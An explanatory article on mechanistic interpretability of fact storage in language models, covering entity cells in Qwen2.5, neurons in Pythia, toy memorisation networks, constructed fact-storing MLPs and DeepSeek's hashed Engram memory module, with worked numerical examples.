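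The warning applies to ordinary models too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a much wider range of text they also fired for many unrelated token combinations. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly came from German words starting with "Schönhe". Adding the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, similar to the mechanism proposed for names in single-step detokenization.

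In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona and colleagues describe much more selective neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, which they call entity cells. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that represents only one's grandmother. The term comes from a mocking story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students in 1969 (Quanta Magazine, *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories*, 2025).

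### Finding a cell

Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places, films and so on. For each entity, they looked for the neuron that responds most strongly and consistently at the last token of its name.

They first ran 399 generic statements through the model to get each neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ. They then ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and standardized each activation a:

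z = (a − μ) / σ

The stability score is the squared mean of z across the entity's prompts, divided by its standard deviation:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The highest-scoring neuron in the model becomes the candidate entity cell.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.1 on the generic statements, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On two prompts about Obama, it is 3.9 and 4.3, so z is 19 and 21. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives a score of 400. Here is how this neuron compares with two others:

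| Neuron | z on first prompt | z on second prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and steady | 19 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 400 |
| Stronger but variable | 24 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 150 |
| Weak, with two nearly equal values | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 0.01 | 906 |

The third neuron scores highest although it hardly responds to Obama. This is a real risk because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and some of the about 530,000 neurons in Qwen2.5 7B will give nearly equal values for both prompts by chance.

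The same neuron came first in both the base model and its instruction-tuned version for 190 of the 200 entities, which suggests that luck explains few of the cells. Instruction tuning changes the weights slightly, which would easily widen a gap of 0.02 between two values to 0.1 and cut the third neuron's score to about 180. Neurons that came first by luck should therefore have lost their place much more often.

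The top neuron was in layers 0 to 5, out of 28, for 99% of the entities. Yona and colleagues point out that nothing in the architecture requires this. But the score favors early layers, because it penalizes neurons that vary with the rest of the prompt, and later layers take in more of the surrounding text. The second neuron in the table could be just as important for recalling facts about Obama. However, the same score gave a broader and deeper spread of top neurons in four models from other families, so its bias can't be the only reason for the early concentration in Qwen.

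### Suppressing and injecting a cell

A neuron may respond to Obama without contributing to the model's recall of facts about him. To test for this, Yona and colleagues gradually turned down each neuron and measured recall of facts about its entity and about others. When they turned down the Obama neuron (neuron 10,941 in layer 2), recall of facts about Obama collapsed, but the model could still recall facts about Trump.

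The cells of 131 entities passed an automatic filter based on this kind of test. The filter also required each cell to be in an early layer and checked that suppressing it didn't simply break the model.

These results don't quite show that Qwen needs the cells. The researchers scaled each cell's activation from its normal value (α = 1) through zero to α = −3, where the cell writes the opposite of its usual output, three times as strongly. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1 unit towards recognizing Obama and the model needs at least 7. Setting one neuron to zero leaves 9, so the model still recognizes him. Setting it to −3 leaves only 6, so recall fails even though no single neuron was necessary. The results between α = 1 and α = 0 are therefore better evidence of what the model normally depends on.

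The second test asked whether a cell is enough to produce the knowledge when the name is missing. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X". At this token, they set all the neurons in the cell's layer to their average values over many entities, and then changed only the cell:

new activation = m + α(v − m)

Here m is the cell's average value over entities, and v is its value for the missing entity. The injection recovered 63.3% of the answers that Qwen got right when the prompt included the name, compared with 1.8% for controls. The controls included injecting another entity's cell, so a large change to an arbitrary neuron isn't enough. Injecting the five best neurons instead of one made almost no difference.

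The average entity vector contributes to the answer. It can mark X as an entity for later layers, while the cell specifies which one. But the average is the same for every entity, so it can't explain why the right cell produces the right answer.

The strength of the injection is a bigger concern. Yona and colleagues tried nine values of α for each entity, from 1 to 200, and kept the best. With m = 0.5 and v = 4, an α of 200 sets the activation to 700.5, far beyond anything the name would produce. An activation this large can make a small component of the neuron's output dominate. The researchers acknowledge that choosing α separately for each entity may make the results too optimistic, and suggest repeating the experiment with a fixed value. A fixed α of 1 would be the most informative, because it would show what the neuron does at its natural strength.

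They also counted an entity as a success if the injected cell restored at least 30% of the probability the answer has when the name is present, and if this percentage was at least 5 points higher than both the result with no injection and the result with the wrong cell. A single cell met this standard for 41 of the 79 entities with known answers.

On the full set of 131 entities, 74 succeeded. This rate is slightly higher than the one for known answers, even though the full set includes questions Qwen couldn't answer. This can happen because success is measured relative to the right answer's probability when the name is present. If that probability is only 0.2%, raising the probability without the name from 0.04% to 0.07% counts as a success. The result for known answers is therefore more meaningful, but it still mostly depends on the answer's first token, which an injected cell might favor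 through a loose association.

### The whole name or its last word?

An entity cell could be an AND gate for the tokens of a name, or it could detect a single distinctive token. The Obama cell does little to distinguish these possibilities, since "Barack" and "Obama" each nearly identify him on their own.

Many of the other names don't need combining either. Only 91 of the 200 have more than one word, and 17 of these are titles like *The Matrix*, with "The" followed by a single word. Some of the single words span several tokens, such as "Vajiralongkorn", the name of the king of Thailand, but most are names like "Paris" or "Japan".

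| Names | Entities | Cells that passed the suppression filter |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 109 | 76 (70%) |
| More than one word | 91 | 55 (60%) |
| People with more than one word in their name | 32 | 15 (47%) |

The last row is most similar to the athletes in Pythia and has the lowest success rate, but it includes Will Smith and Michael Jackson. Their names consist of common parts, so their cells are the most interesting for detokenization.

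The published list of cells also contains a natural test. Four pairs of entities in it have names that end in the same word:

| Names | Top cell |
|---|---|
| Troy and Helen of Troy | the same |
| Japan and Empire of Japan | the same |
| Madrid and Atlético de Madrid | the same |
| Mexico and New Mexico | different |

Three of the four pairs share a neuron. Japan and the Empire of Japan are closely related, but Madrid is a city and Atlético de Madrid is a football club, and both passed the suppression filter with the same neuron. This neuron seems to respond to the word "Madrid" more than to either entity, and suppressing it presumably harms the model's recall about any name ending in that word.

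New Mexico is a counterexample. Its cell is in layer 4, while Mexico's is in layer 1, so the model seems to distinguish the state from the country once it has combined the tokens. Some of the longest names, such as "Confederate States of America" and "Republic of China 1912–1949", have their top cell in layer 0, where the model can have done little to combine tokens. None of the 16 cells in layer 0 passed the filter.

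Other tests suggest that some neurons respond to more than a particular token. Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name had the same top neuron. "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" also shared a top neuron, in layer 2, although they have no tokens in common. The name of Paris in several languages and scripts had the same top neuron in layer 1.

The FBI example is hard to explain with a hash that depends only on the tokens, because such a hash should give the acronym and the full name unrelated codes. By layer 2, the model must already be using something it has learned about the two forms. The Paris example is less informative because Qwen may already have similar embeddings for the city's name in different languages, in which case a neuron could respond to all of them without combining tokens.

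These tests use different tokens for the same entity. A complementary test would recombine the same tokens to name different entities. For example, the cells for Will Smith and Michael Jackson should stay inactive on "Michael Smith" and "Will Jackson". Google DeepMind's non-linear excess could then show whether each cell computes the AND itself.

### How exclusive are the cells?

The stability score compares an entity with generic statements, not with other entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every US president could get a high score for Obama. *Do I Know This Entity?* found directions in another model that respond to known entities in general, and a neuron aligned with such a direction could also score highly.

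If general neurons had often ranked first, many entities would have shared a top neuron, but the list contains 197 different neurons for 200 entities. Tests with the wrong neurons also show that one entity's neuron usually can't replace another's. Scaling Obama's neuron to −3 didn't damage recall about Trump, as it should have if that neuron were strongly active and important for Trump.

This is good evidence that the cells distinguish among these 200 entities, but it doesn't show that they respond to nothing else. The compound-word neurons in Pythia also looked almost perfectly selective until Gurnee and colleagues examined a wider range of text. They stressed that rare additional triggers are hard to rule out, even for a neuron that seemed to respond only to French.

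Other studies have used scores that compare concepts directly. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks all inputs by a neuron's activation and calculates the average precision, which is 1 if every input about the chosen concept ranks above all the others. For example, if the ten prompts about Obama activate his cell more strongly than any other prompts do, its average precision is 1. If ten prompts about an unrelated person activate the cell even more strongly, its average precision falls to 0.33, but its stability score for Obama stays the same.

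*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) instead measures how much of a neuron's total activation energy comes from the group of inputs it specializes in. It found that a neuron with specialized weights does not necessarily activate only for those inputs. Suppose energy is the squared activation, and a neuron has a value of 20 for Obama and 1 for every other entity. Obama accounts for 67% of the energy among 200 entities, but only 7% among 5,000. The average precision would be 1 in both cases, because it measures whether Obama ranks above the other entities, not his share of the total energy.

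Either score would be easy to compute for entity cells, preferably on thousands of entities and a large sample of ordinary text.

### Does the cell contain the facts?

Suppressing a neuron can damage recall even if the facts are stored elsewhere. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that "knowledge neurons" store particular facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied their method to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, using 20 prompts, and found largely the same neurons each time. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that control how information flows through the model, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average.

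Entity cells clearly differ in that almost every entity has its own, but they needn't contain the facts either. Yona and colleagues think they give access to knowledge stored across many later components. On this view, a cell first identifies Obama, and later layers then look up his wife, party or birthplace.

This would be lookup with an interpretable intermediate step. The cell does the same job as a hash code, but each entity is represented by one active neuron instead of a scrambled pattern that means nothing by itself. Under single-step detokenization, by contrast, the cell's output vector would contain the facts.

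An experiment could test where the model gets a fact, such as the name of Obama's wife, by injecting Obama's cell and holding the outputs of the next few MLPs at their averages. If the model could still give her name, the name would probably be in the cell's output already. If it couldn't, the later MLPs would probably be looking the name up, although they might just be amplifying a weak signal.

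Yona and colleagues tried to make the model name a different spouse for Obama without changing six other facts about him. They optimized a vector to add at the layer of Obama's cell, with a penalty for changing the other facts. This is only one example, and the vector could use any direction in the residual stream, so it provides little evidence about what the cell itself writes.

### Weaker effects in other models

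The method covered seven models, including the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, in which 123 cells passed the suppression filter. The other families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Entities that also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

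The injection results in this table use up to five neurons per entity. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the neurons that passed the first test did about as well on the second as those in Qwen. However, suppressing a neuron in OLMo also harmed recall about the comparison entity. In all four non-Qwen models, different forms of a name led to exactly the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Qwen3 8B's top neurons were also mostly in early layers, but suppressing and injecting them had weaker effects than in Qwen2.5.

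Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since all these models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters. Yona and colleagues suggest that the training data may play a role. Another possible explanation is that the other models recognize entities with small groups of neurons, which a search for the single most stable neuron would miss. In Pythia 2.8B, removing individual neurons had revealed no set that mattered for all nine facts about Michael Jordan, and the most striking neuron responded to baseball players in general.

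Neurons that specialize in one concept also exist outside Qwen. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) discusses a set of them in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which researchers identified from the tokens that each neuron's output vector promotes. These aren't necessarily entity cells, because a neuron whose output promotes one concept may still respond to many different inputs.

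### Frequent and rare names

All 200 entities are popular, so the model could have dedicated neurons for popular entities and still store each of the others across many neurons. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5 7B have about 114,000 neurons in total, far too few for each of the millions of entities in Wikipedia to have its own.

A few very common entities could each have their own neuron, and a model would gain a lot from this. If an entity's frequency in the training text is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 1,000 most frequent of a million entities account for about 52% of mentions. Reserving a neuron for each of those 1,000 would use less than 1% of the neurons in those six layers and avoid interference on about half the mentions. Real counts can be similarly uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found this kind of distribution for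 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2 13B.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that especially important features might get dedicated neurons while most features share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for facts about people, such as their occupation, only in sufficiently large models. The division between dedicated and shared neurons could also become sharper in larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests the prediction that neurons with close matches in other models become more selective relative to the remaining neurons as models grow.

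To test whether frequency matters, researchers would need a model whose training text they can search. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models and counts of entity mentions in their training data. It found that frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns or forgets a fact, so an experiment should compare frequent and rare entities about which the model knows similar facts equally well. The names should also have the same number of tokens and equally distinctive last tokens.

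For each entity, the researchers could rank neurons by their effect on one set of prompts. On other prompts, they could then replace the activations of the top 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons with their averages and see how many it takes to halve the probability of the right answers. If frequent entities typically need one neuron and rare ones need hundreds, the model probably uses both kinds of storage. If both need hundreds, the entity cells in Qwen may be peculiar to that family or to the extreme settings in the experiments.

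Failing to find a single important neuron for a rare name wouldn't show that storage is diffuse, because the ranking might have missed that neuron. If storage is diffuse, removing a random half of the top 1,000 neurons should substantially damage recall whichever half is removed. If recall instead depends on one neuron among them, it would collapse in about half of the trials and barely change in the others.

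## Small networks trained to memorise token pairs

Nobody has a list of everything a language model's neurons store, which makes it hard to work out how they store any one fact. Names also contain hints. In Pythia, a probe could correctly predict an athlete's sport about half the time from the separate tokens, without any lookup. Researchers avoid both problems by training small networks, or toy models, on made-up facts, so they know every fact the network has to store. They assign the answers at random, so the answer for one pair of tokens doesn't help predict the answer for another, and the network can only memorise.

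In July 2026, two researchers built a public challenge around a toy model of this kind. They asked others to write down weights that store as many random facts as a trained network does, without gradient descent, the usual training method of repeatedly adjusting weights to reduce error. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to do this.

### The network and its facts

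Each fact consists of two input tokens and a label, analogous to a first name, a surname and a sport. A program lists all possible pairs, shuffles the list, keeps as many pairs as the experiment needs, and divides the labels among them as evenly as possible. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a related toy model trained on every possible pair. Its two inputs stand for an entity and a question about it, such as "Michael Jordan" and "plays the sport of".

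The network for the challenge has two tables of input weights and one layer of ReLU neurons. For neuron n,

hₙ = ReLU(Fₙ(first token) + Lₙ(second token))

score(label) = U(label, 1)·h₁ + U(label, 2)·h₂ + …

The network outputs the label with the highest score. F and L play the same role as the two tables in the simplified version of Pythia, except that they already include the neurons' input weights. The network always has fewer neurons than input tokens.

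The researchers chose this design after training many versions of a one-layer transformer with different parts switched on or off. For each version, they searched for the largest number of facts it could learn without error. Adding an MLP helped most, raising this number by 60% to 373%. Without an MLP or normalization, a network that just adds two embeddings gives every label a linear score and has the swapped-name problem. It learned 208 of the 1,024 possible facts.

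Attention was unnecessary. Networks with two separate embedding tables generally learned the most facts, followed by networks with uniform attention, which weights both tokens equally, and then networks with ordinary learned attention. Learned attention can do everything uniform attention can, so it must have been harder to train. These results fit the finding that a plain sum of token vectors is nearly all that Pythia's MLPs need. But the toy task is easy for attention, since it has only two tokens, always in the same positions.

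These numbers measure what a network learns in training, which may be less than it can store. One version with normalization but no biases did almost as badly as a network without an MLP. When another researcher copied in the weights of a network trained without normalization, this version got all 672 facts right, although it had never got more than 504 right through its own training.

### Reading silence as the answer

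The two researchers also wrote their own algorithm for setting the weights. It assigns each label a set of neurons and makes all of them inactive on every fact with that label. The network then outputs the label whose neurons are all inactive.

Using inactive neurons to indicate a label solves a practical problem. If active neurons indicated the label instead, a wrong label with only some of its neurons active could still get the highest score if those activations were large enough. Inactive neurons don't vary in this way, because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for any negative input.

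The algorithm sets the input weights for one neuron at a time:

1. List all facts whose label uses this neuron.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that are most common in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, give both tokens a weight of 0.
4. Give all remaining tokens a weight of +1.

For a listed fact, the two weights then sum to at most zero, so the neuron is inactive. For other facts, the +1s make it as active as possible. Each label's score gets the same negative weight from all of its own neurons and zero weight from the others.

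In a hypothetical example using the names from the swapped-name problem, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball. The network uses neurons 1 and 2 for basketball and neurons 3 and 4 for baseball.

| Neuron | Michael | Tim | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basketball) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 (basketball) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 (baseball) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
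| 4 (baseball) | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With output weights of −1, the network gives these scores:

| Name | Active neuron | Basketball score | Baseball score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The right label always scores exactly zero and the wrong one scores less. No linear score could separate these four names.

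In this tiny example, every neuron ends up responding to one name. Larger networks have to share neurons between labels, and this is where the method runs out of room. A neuron that belongs to several labels has to be silent on all their facts, so it needs more weights of −1, which also silence it on facts with other labels. The network fails when all the neurons of a wrong label happen to be silent too. If a label has ten neurons and each is silent on half of the other facts, this happens for about one in 1,000 of those facts. If each is silent on 80% of them, it happens for about one in nine. (These figures assume that the neurons go silent independently.)

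Trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-written ones of the same size when 90% of the answers had to be right, and this ratio stayed roughly the same as the networks grew. When every answer had to be right, the ratio was about 27 in one comparison and increased with size, perhaps because a single accidental tie prevents a perfect score. Keeping the hand-written input weights and training only the output weights reduced the ratio to about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy.

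Trained networks don't seem to use silence in this way. Their labels correspond to patterns of active neurons, and the activations vary more gradually. When the researchers gave a trained network only as many facts as the hand-written one could hold, its input weights did form three clusters, one around zero and one on each side, much like −1, 0 and +1. In a network filled to capacity, the weights were much more spread out. The solution a network learns may therefore depend on how full it is, which matters when comparing toy models with language models.

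### Names that cancel out

Training sometimes produces neurons that signal by staying inactive. In another toy experiment, a network with six ReLU neurons had to distinguish the names of eight famous athletes from mismatched names such as "Peyton Ruth".

The researchers had first designed a solution by hand. Each neuron fires for four of the athletes, and each athlete activates a different set of three neurons. A mismatched name activates at most two, so the network classifies a name as famous if at least three neurons fire. This design is much like single-step detokenization, and just 12 neurons would be enough for 64 names.

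A couple of neurons in the trained network worked this way, but others had formed pairs that did something the researchers hadn't expected. Each pair gives every first name a number and the matching surname the opposite number, for instance +1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, or +2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. The numbers of a real name cancel out. "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1, so one of the two neurons becomes active and votes against the name. (One neuron responds to positive sums and the other to negative ones.)

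Two such neurons can recognize any number of names, provided that no two names share a token. Real names often do. If Michael Jordan, Michael Jackson and Janet Jackson all have to add up to zero, then so does Janet Jordan. The neurons also give the same zero output for every famous person, so a later layer couldn't use it to look up the person's sport. At most, a language model could use this trick to detect that a name is familiar.

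### The price of a random hash

In a network with only one layer of neurons, the hidden neurons have to produce the hash code and the output weights have to do the lookup, because there aren't separate MLP layers for the two steps. The two hypotheses then differ mainly in whether the hidden neurons depend on the facts being memorised. A pure hash would combine the tokens in the same way whatever the labels were.

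One baseline in the challenge was a network whose hash ignores the labels. Its input tables were filled with random numbers and frozen, and only its output weights were trained. It stored significantly fewer facts than the network with hand-written input weights and trained output weights, which itself stored fewer than a fully trained network by a factor of 3.5. At the sizes tested, the random version therefore fell short of full training by a factor of more than 3.5. It improved somewhat faster with size, so the gap may be smaller in large networks.

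There are two reasons not to extrapolate this loss of capacity directly to language models. Freezing the input weights leaves fewer weights in which to store facts, which would reduce capacity even if the random code were excellent. The toy task also has only one label per pair. In a language model, a single code for "Michael Jordan" could help retrieve his sport, team and shirt number, so many facts would share the weights that produce it.

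A random ReLU layer is not a very good hash. If the two tokens contribute equally to each neuron's input, the weights are normally distributed, and there are no biases, only about 15% of the variation in the layer's output is specific to the pair. The rest comes from the tokens separately. This corresponds to 38% on Google DeepMind's measure of broken additive structure, which is within the range for Pythia's shuffled MLPs and well below the values for most of the trained ones.

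Training could have raised Pythia's score by producing a better general-purpose hash or by tuning neurons to known names. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities in a toy model by freezing the input weights of a fully trained network, giving the same token pairs new random labels, and retraining only the output weights. If the network stored nearly as many facts as before, its input weights would be a good hash for any set of labels. If it did no better than a network with random input weights, training would have tuned the neurons to the original labels.

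### Every neuron takes part

A random hash can still be useful if the network reads it with enough neurons. For example, a network might have 400 neurons and take full names made from 100 first names and 100 surnames. Each neuron has a list containing a random half of the first names and a random half of the surnames, and it outputs 1 if both parts of the input are on its list. Any full name therefore activates about 100 neurons.

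To detect Michael Jordan, the next layer adds the active neurons that list both "Michael" and "Jordan", or neither, and subtracts those that list only one. If the input is Michael Jordan, every active neuron lists both tokens, so the score is about 100. For any other name, even Michael Smith, about half of the active neurons are added and half are subtracted, so the score is around 0, give or take 10.

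These 400 neurons are enough to recognize each of the 10,000 possible names, but storing a label for many names is harder. If the output for basketball adds up the detectors for 100 players, their combined error is about 100, as large as the signal. The network then needs either carefully adjusted output weights or more neurons.

The neurons in this example have the same form as those of single-step detokenization. They are a hash because coin flips determined the lists. If training instead fits the lists to the facts, the same neurons become part of the lookup. Inspecting the inputs that activate a neuron may therefore not be enough to tell hashing from lookup.

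In the universal-AND problem, a network must compute an AND for every possible pair of inputs with a limited number of neurons. Small networks trained on this problem in 2025 also developed dense circuits, in which each neuron contributes to many outputs.

If language models store names in the same way, removing one neuron should have little effect on any particular fact. This was true of most of the computation in Pythia, but not of the entity cells in Qwen2.5. But all pairs are equally common in the toy tasks, so training doesn't favour reserving a neuron for any of them. A toy model trained on data where some pairs appear thousands of times more often than others would better test whether frequent names get their own neurons.

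### Random gates and a solved table

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, give a recipe that comes close to a literal hash and lookup. It uses a gated MLP, the type found in many newer language models. Each neuron takes two readings of its input x and multiplies them:

hₙ = σ(gₙ·x) × (aₙ·x)

The first factor is the gate, with σ as the nonlinear function, and the second is an ordinary linear reading.

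The paper's simplest version works like a table with rows and columns. Each input is the first token's vector minus the second token's vector, and all the token vectors are perpendicular to one another. A ReLU gate lets only the first token's neuron through, which selects a row. That neuron has one weight for each possible second token, and the weight for the second token in the input contains the stored value. The network doesn't need scrambling, but it needs a neuron for every first token.

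The two researchers behind the challenge found a similar table for ordinary ReLU networks with one more neuron than there are first tokens. The first token switches off all but one of the selecting neurons, and the second token sets that neuron's activation to the number of the label. The extra neuron is always on and helps the output weights map each number to its label. This network can store every possible pair without error, but it uses only two active neurons per fact, and the researchers doubt that training would ever produce it.

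The general version replaces the row selection with random gates. It first chooses all the gate weights gₙ at random, without looking at the facts. The gate values for each input are then fixed numbers, so every fact gives one linear equation for the unknown weights aₙ:

σ(g₁·x)(a₁·x) + σ(g₂·x)(a₂·x) + … = the value to store

An ordinary equation solver can find the remaining weights. With d input dimensions and h neurons, there are d × h of them, and Dugan and colleagues prove that, for suitable gates and almost any set of inputs, a solution exists whenever d × h is at least the number of facts.

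Two gates are enough to distinguish real players from swapped names. Suppose the random weights produce the gate values below, and the target is 1 for the real players and 0 for the swapped names.

| Name | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Reading a₁·x | Reading a₂·x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
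| Tim Jordan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readings are linear, so in each of their columns the real names and the swapped names add up to the same total. Only the gates differ enough between names to make the right outputs possible.

The MLP needs more than one number to identify a label, but storing a full output vector of d numbers for every fact would take too many weights. It instead stores a much shorter code for each label and expands the code with a random matrix. The code's length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, provided that the labels' vectors aren't too tightly clustered.

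The gates act as the hash, since they turn each input into a pattern unrelated to its label. The solved weights are the lookup table, but the table has no separate entries because each equation involves all the unknown weights. Changing one fact generally means changing many of the weights and checking that every other equation still holds. Another researcher who worked on the challenge reported that adding a fact to a related kind of gated layer meant readjusting everything the layer had already stored.

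The random gates again make storage less efficient. The constructed MLPs needed about 20 times as many parameters as trained ones to store the same facts. Training the part that maps inputs to short codes, including its gates, tripled the number of facts the construction could store. When Dugan and colleagues also trained the codes and their expansion, the gap shrank to about fourfold. Some of the inefficiency therefore comes from the two-part design rather than the random numbers.

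The proof assumes inputs with no special relationships, so its general guarantee doesn't cover sums of token vectors, which always obey the swapped-name identity. The gates can still handle these sums in the example above, and the simplest version handles them directly. In preliminary tests on token pairs, the researchers behind the challenge found that an adapted version stored more facts than their own algorithm, even with trained output weights, but far fewer than a fully trained network. They thought training was very unlikely to find anything like the adapted version.

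### Storing facts by adding them up

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use an even simpler lookup that doesn't require solving any equations. Each neuron multiplies two random linear readings of the input. To store a fact, the construction adds the outer product of the answer's vector and the resulting activations to the output weights.

When a new input arrives, each stored answer contributes in proportion to how similar its own input is to the new one. With enough neurons, this similarity is close to the square of the two inputs' dot product, and the squaring solves the swapped-name problem. Suppose the four token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, each name is the sum of two of them, scaled to length 1, and the layer has stored "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

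| Input | Dot product with Michael Jordan | Dot product with Tim Duncan | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A linear memory gives all four names the same support for basketball. Squaring gives the real players twice as much support as the swapped names.

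Multiplying two random readings also makes a better hash than applying a ReLU. Under the same assumptions, half of the variation in the output is specific to the pair of tokens, compared with about 15% for a random ReLU layer. Language models with gated MLPs may therefore be able to hash names better than Pythia, which has no gates, although the gates usually include another nonlinear function.

The other stored facts add noise, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk. For randomly distributed inputs and answers, they show that the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one is at least about

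1 − C·√(F log F / (m·d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the number of input dimensions and C a constant. To keep the noise at the same level, the number of weights therefore has to grow slightly faster than the number of facts. This matches the theoretical limit for how the number of weights must grow, but the limit ignores constant factors, and those are large. Even an improved version, which fits all the weight matrices to the facts by least squares, needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained network.

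A positive gap is enough to retrieve a fact from an exact input, but a noisy input requires a larger gap. Garcia and colleagues inserted trained fact-storing MLPs into a small transformer whose attention had to find the relevant token among irrelevant ones. The transformer could use the stored facts reliably only when the gap was well above zero. A language model's MLPs also receive noisy inputs, because the text before a name slightly changes the vector that reaches them. They therefore can't reliably store as many facts as MLPs of the same size can in toy experiments with exact inputs.

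The paper's title refers to a theorem that one can rewrite an MLP exactly as a memory of this additive type, after suitably rescaling its neurons' activations. The theorem holds for any weights, as long as no neuron's activation is a linear combination of the others' on the stored examples. An MLP with one neuron for each famous person could meet this condition, and so could one with a random hash. The theorem therefore doesn't help decide which of the two training produces in language models.

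### Weights written by AI agents

One of the two researchers behind the challenge has since reported that AI agents, working from the published description, found much better algorithms. These seem to store about as many facts as trained networks, and sometimes slightly more. The researchers were still checking the results and had not yet published them.

If the results hold up, gradient descent is no longer needed to reach a network's full capacity, but they don't show how trained networks store their facts. The researchers have therefore set the agents the harder goal of finding algorithms whose weights and patterns of active neurons also resemble those of trained networks. Another participant suggested testing whether the new solutions tolerate noise, as facts learned by gradient descent do to some extent, and had seen at least one solution that did not.

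## Models given an explicit hashed table of token sequences

Developers can also build a real hashed table into a language model and let training fill it. If early layers use much of their capacity to rebuild fixed combinations of tokens such as "Michael Jordan", the table should free that capacity. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at DeepSeek in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, using a module called Engram. The technique goes back at least to *Hash Embeddings* (Tito Svenstrup and colleagues, 2017), and in 2025 several teams added hashed sequences of tokens or bytes to the input of language models.

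### How the module works

At each token, Engram goes through these steps:

1. It maps recent tokens to simplified forms, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens as one sequence and the last three as another.
3. Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, each for a different table. With two sequences, that makes 16 tables.
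4. It fetches the vector stored in each of the 16 rows and joins them end to end.
5. One learned matrix turns the joined vector into a key k, and another turns it into a value v. The module compares the key with the residual stream h to get a gate α between 0 and 1, and adds αv to the stream.

A small convolution then mixes in the results from nearby positions, but removing it hardly matters. The gate is

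α = σ(h̄·k̄ / √d)

where h̄ and k̄ are h and k rescaled to length √d, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Leaving learned scale factors aside, this equals σ(√d × the cosine similarity of h and k). With 2,560 dimensions, a similarity of 0.05 opens the gate to 0.93, and −0.05 closes it to 0.07.

The rows depend only on the tokens, so two people called Michael Jordan share the same rows. The gate can use the rest of the text, but it scales the whole vector, so it can't pick out the facts about one of the two people.

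### A name and a collision

Engram's hash function multiplies and scrambles bits. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (Kocur, 2026) uses a simpler one for a related module. This function reads the token numbers as the digits of one large number, divides it by the number of rows, and keeps the remainder.

Suppose there are 100 possible tokens, with Michael as number 12 and Jordan as 45. Joining the two numbers gives 1245 for "Michael Jordan". If the table has 7 rows, the name uses row 6, because 1245 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6.

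| Sequence | Number | Row in table 1 (7 rows) | Row in table 2 (11 rows) | Row in table 3 (13 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1245 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Michael Duncan | 1281 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| olive oil | 5683 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

"Michael Jordan" and "olive oil" hash to the same row of the first table. Suppose the model should add 3 to the score for "basketball" after the name and 0 after "olive oil". With only the first table, both would get the same number, so training might settle on 1.5. With all three tables, training can put 0 in the shared row and 1.5 in each of Jordan's other two rows. The rows then add up to 3 for Jordan and 0 for olive oil.

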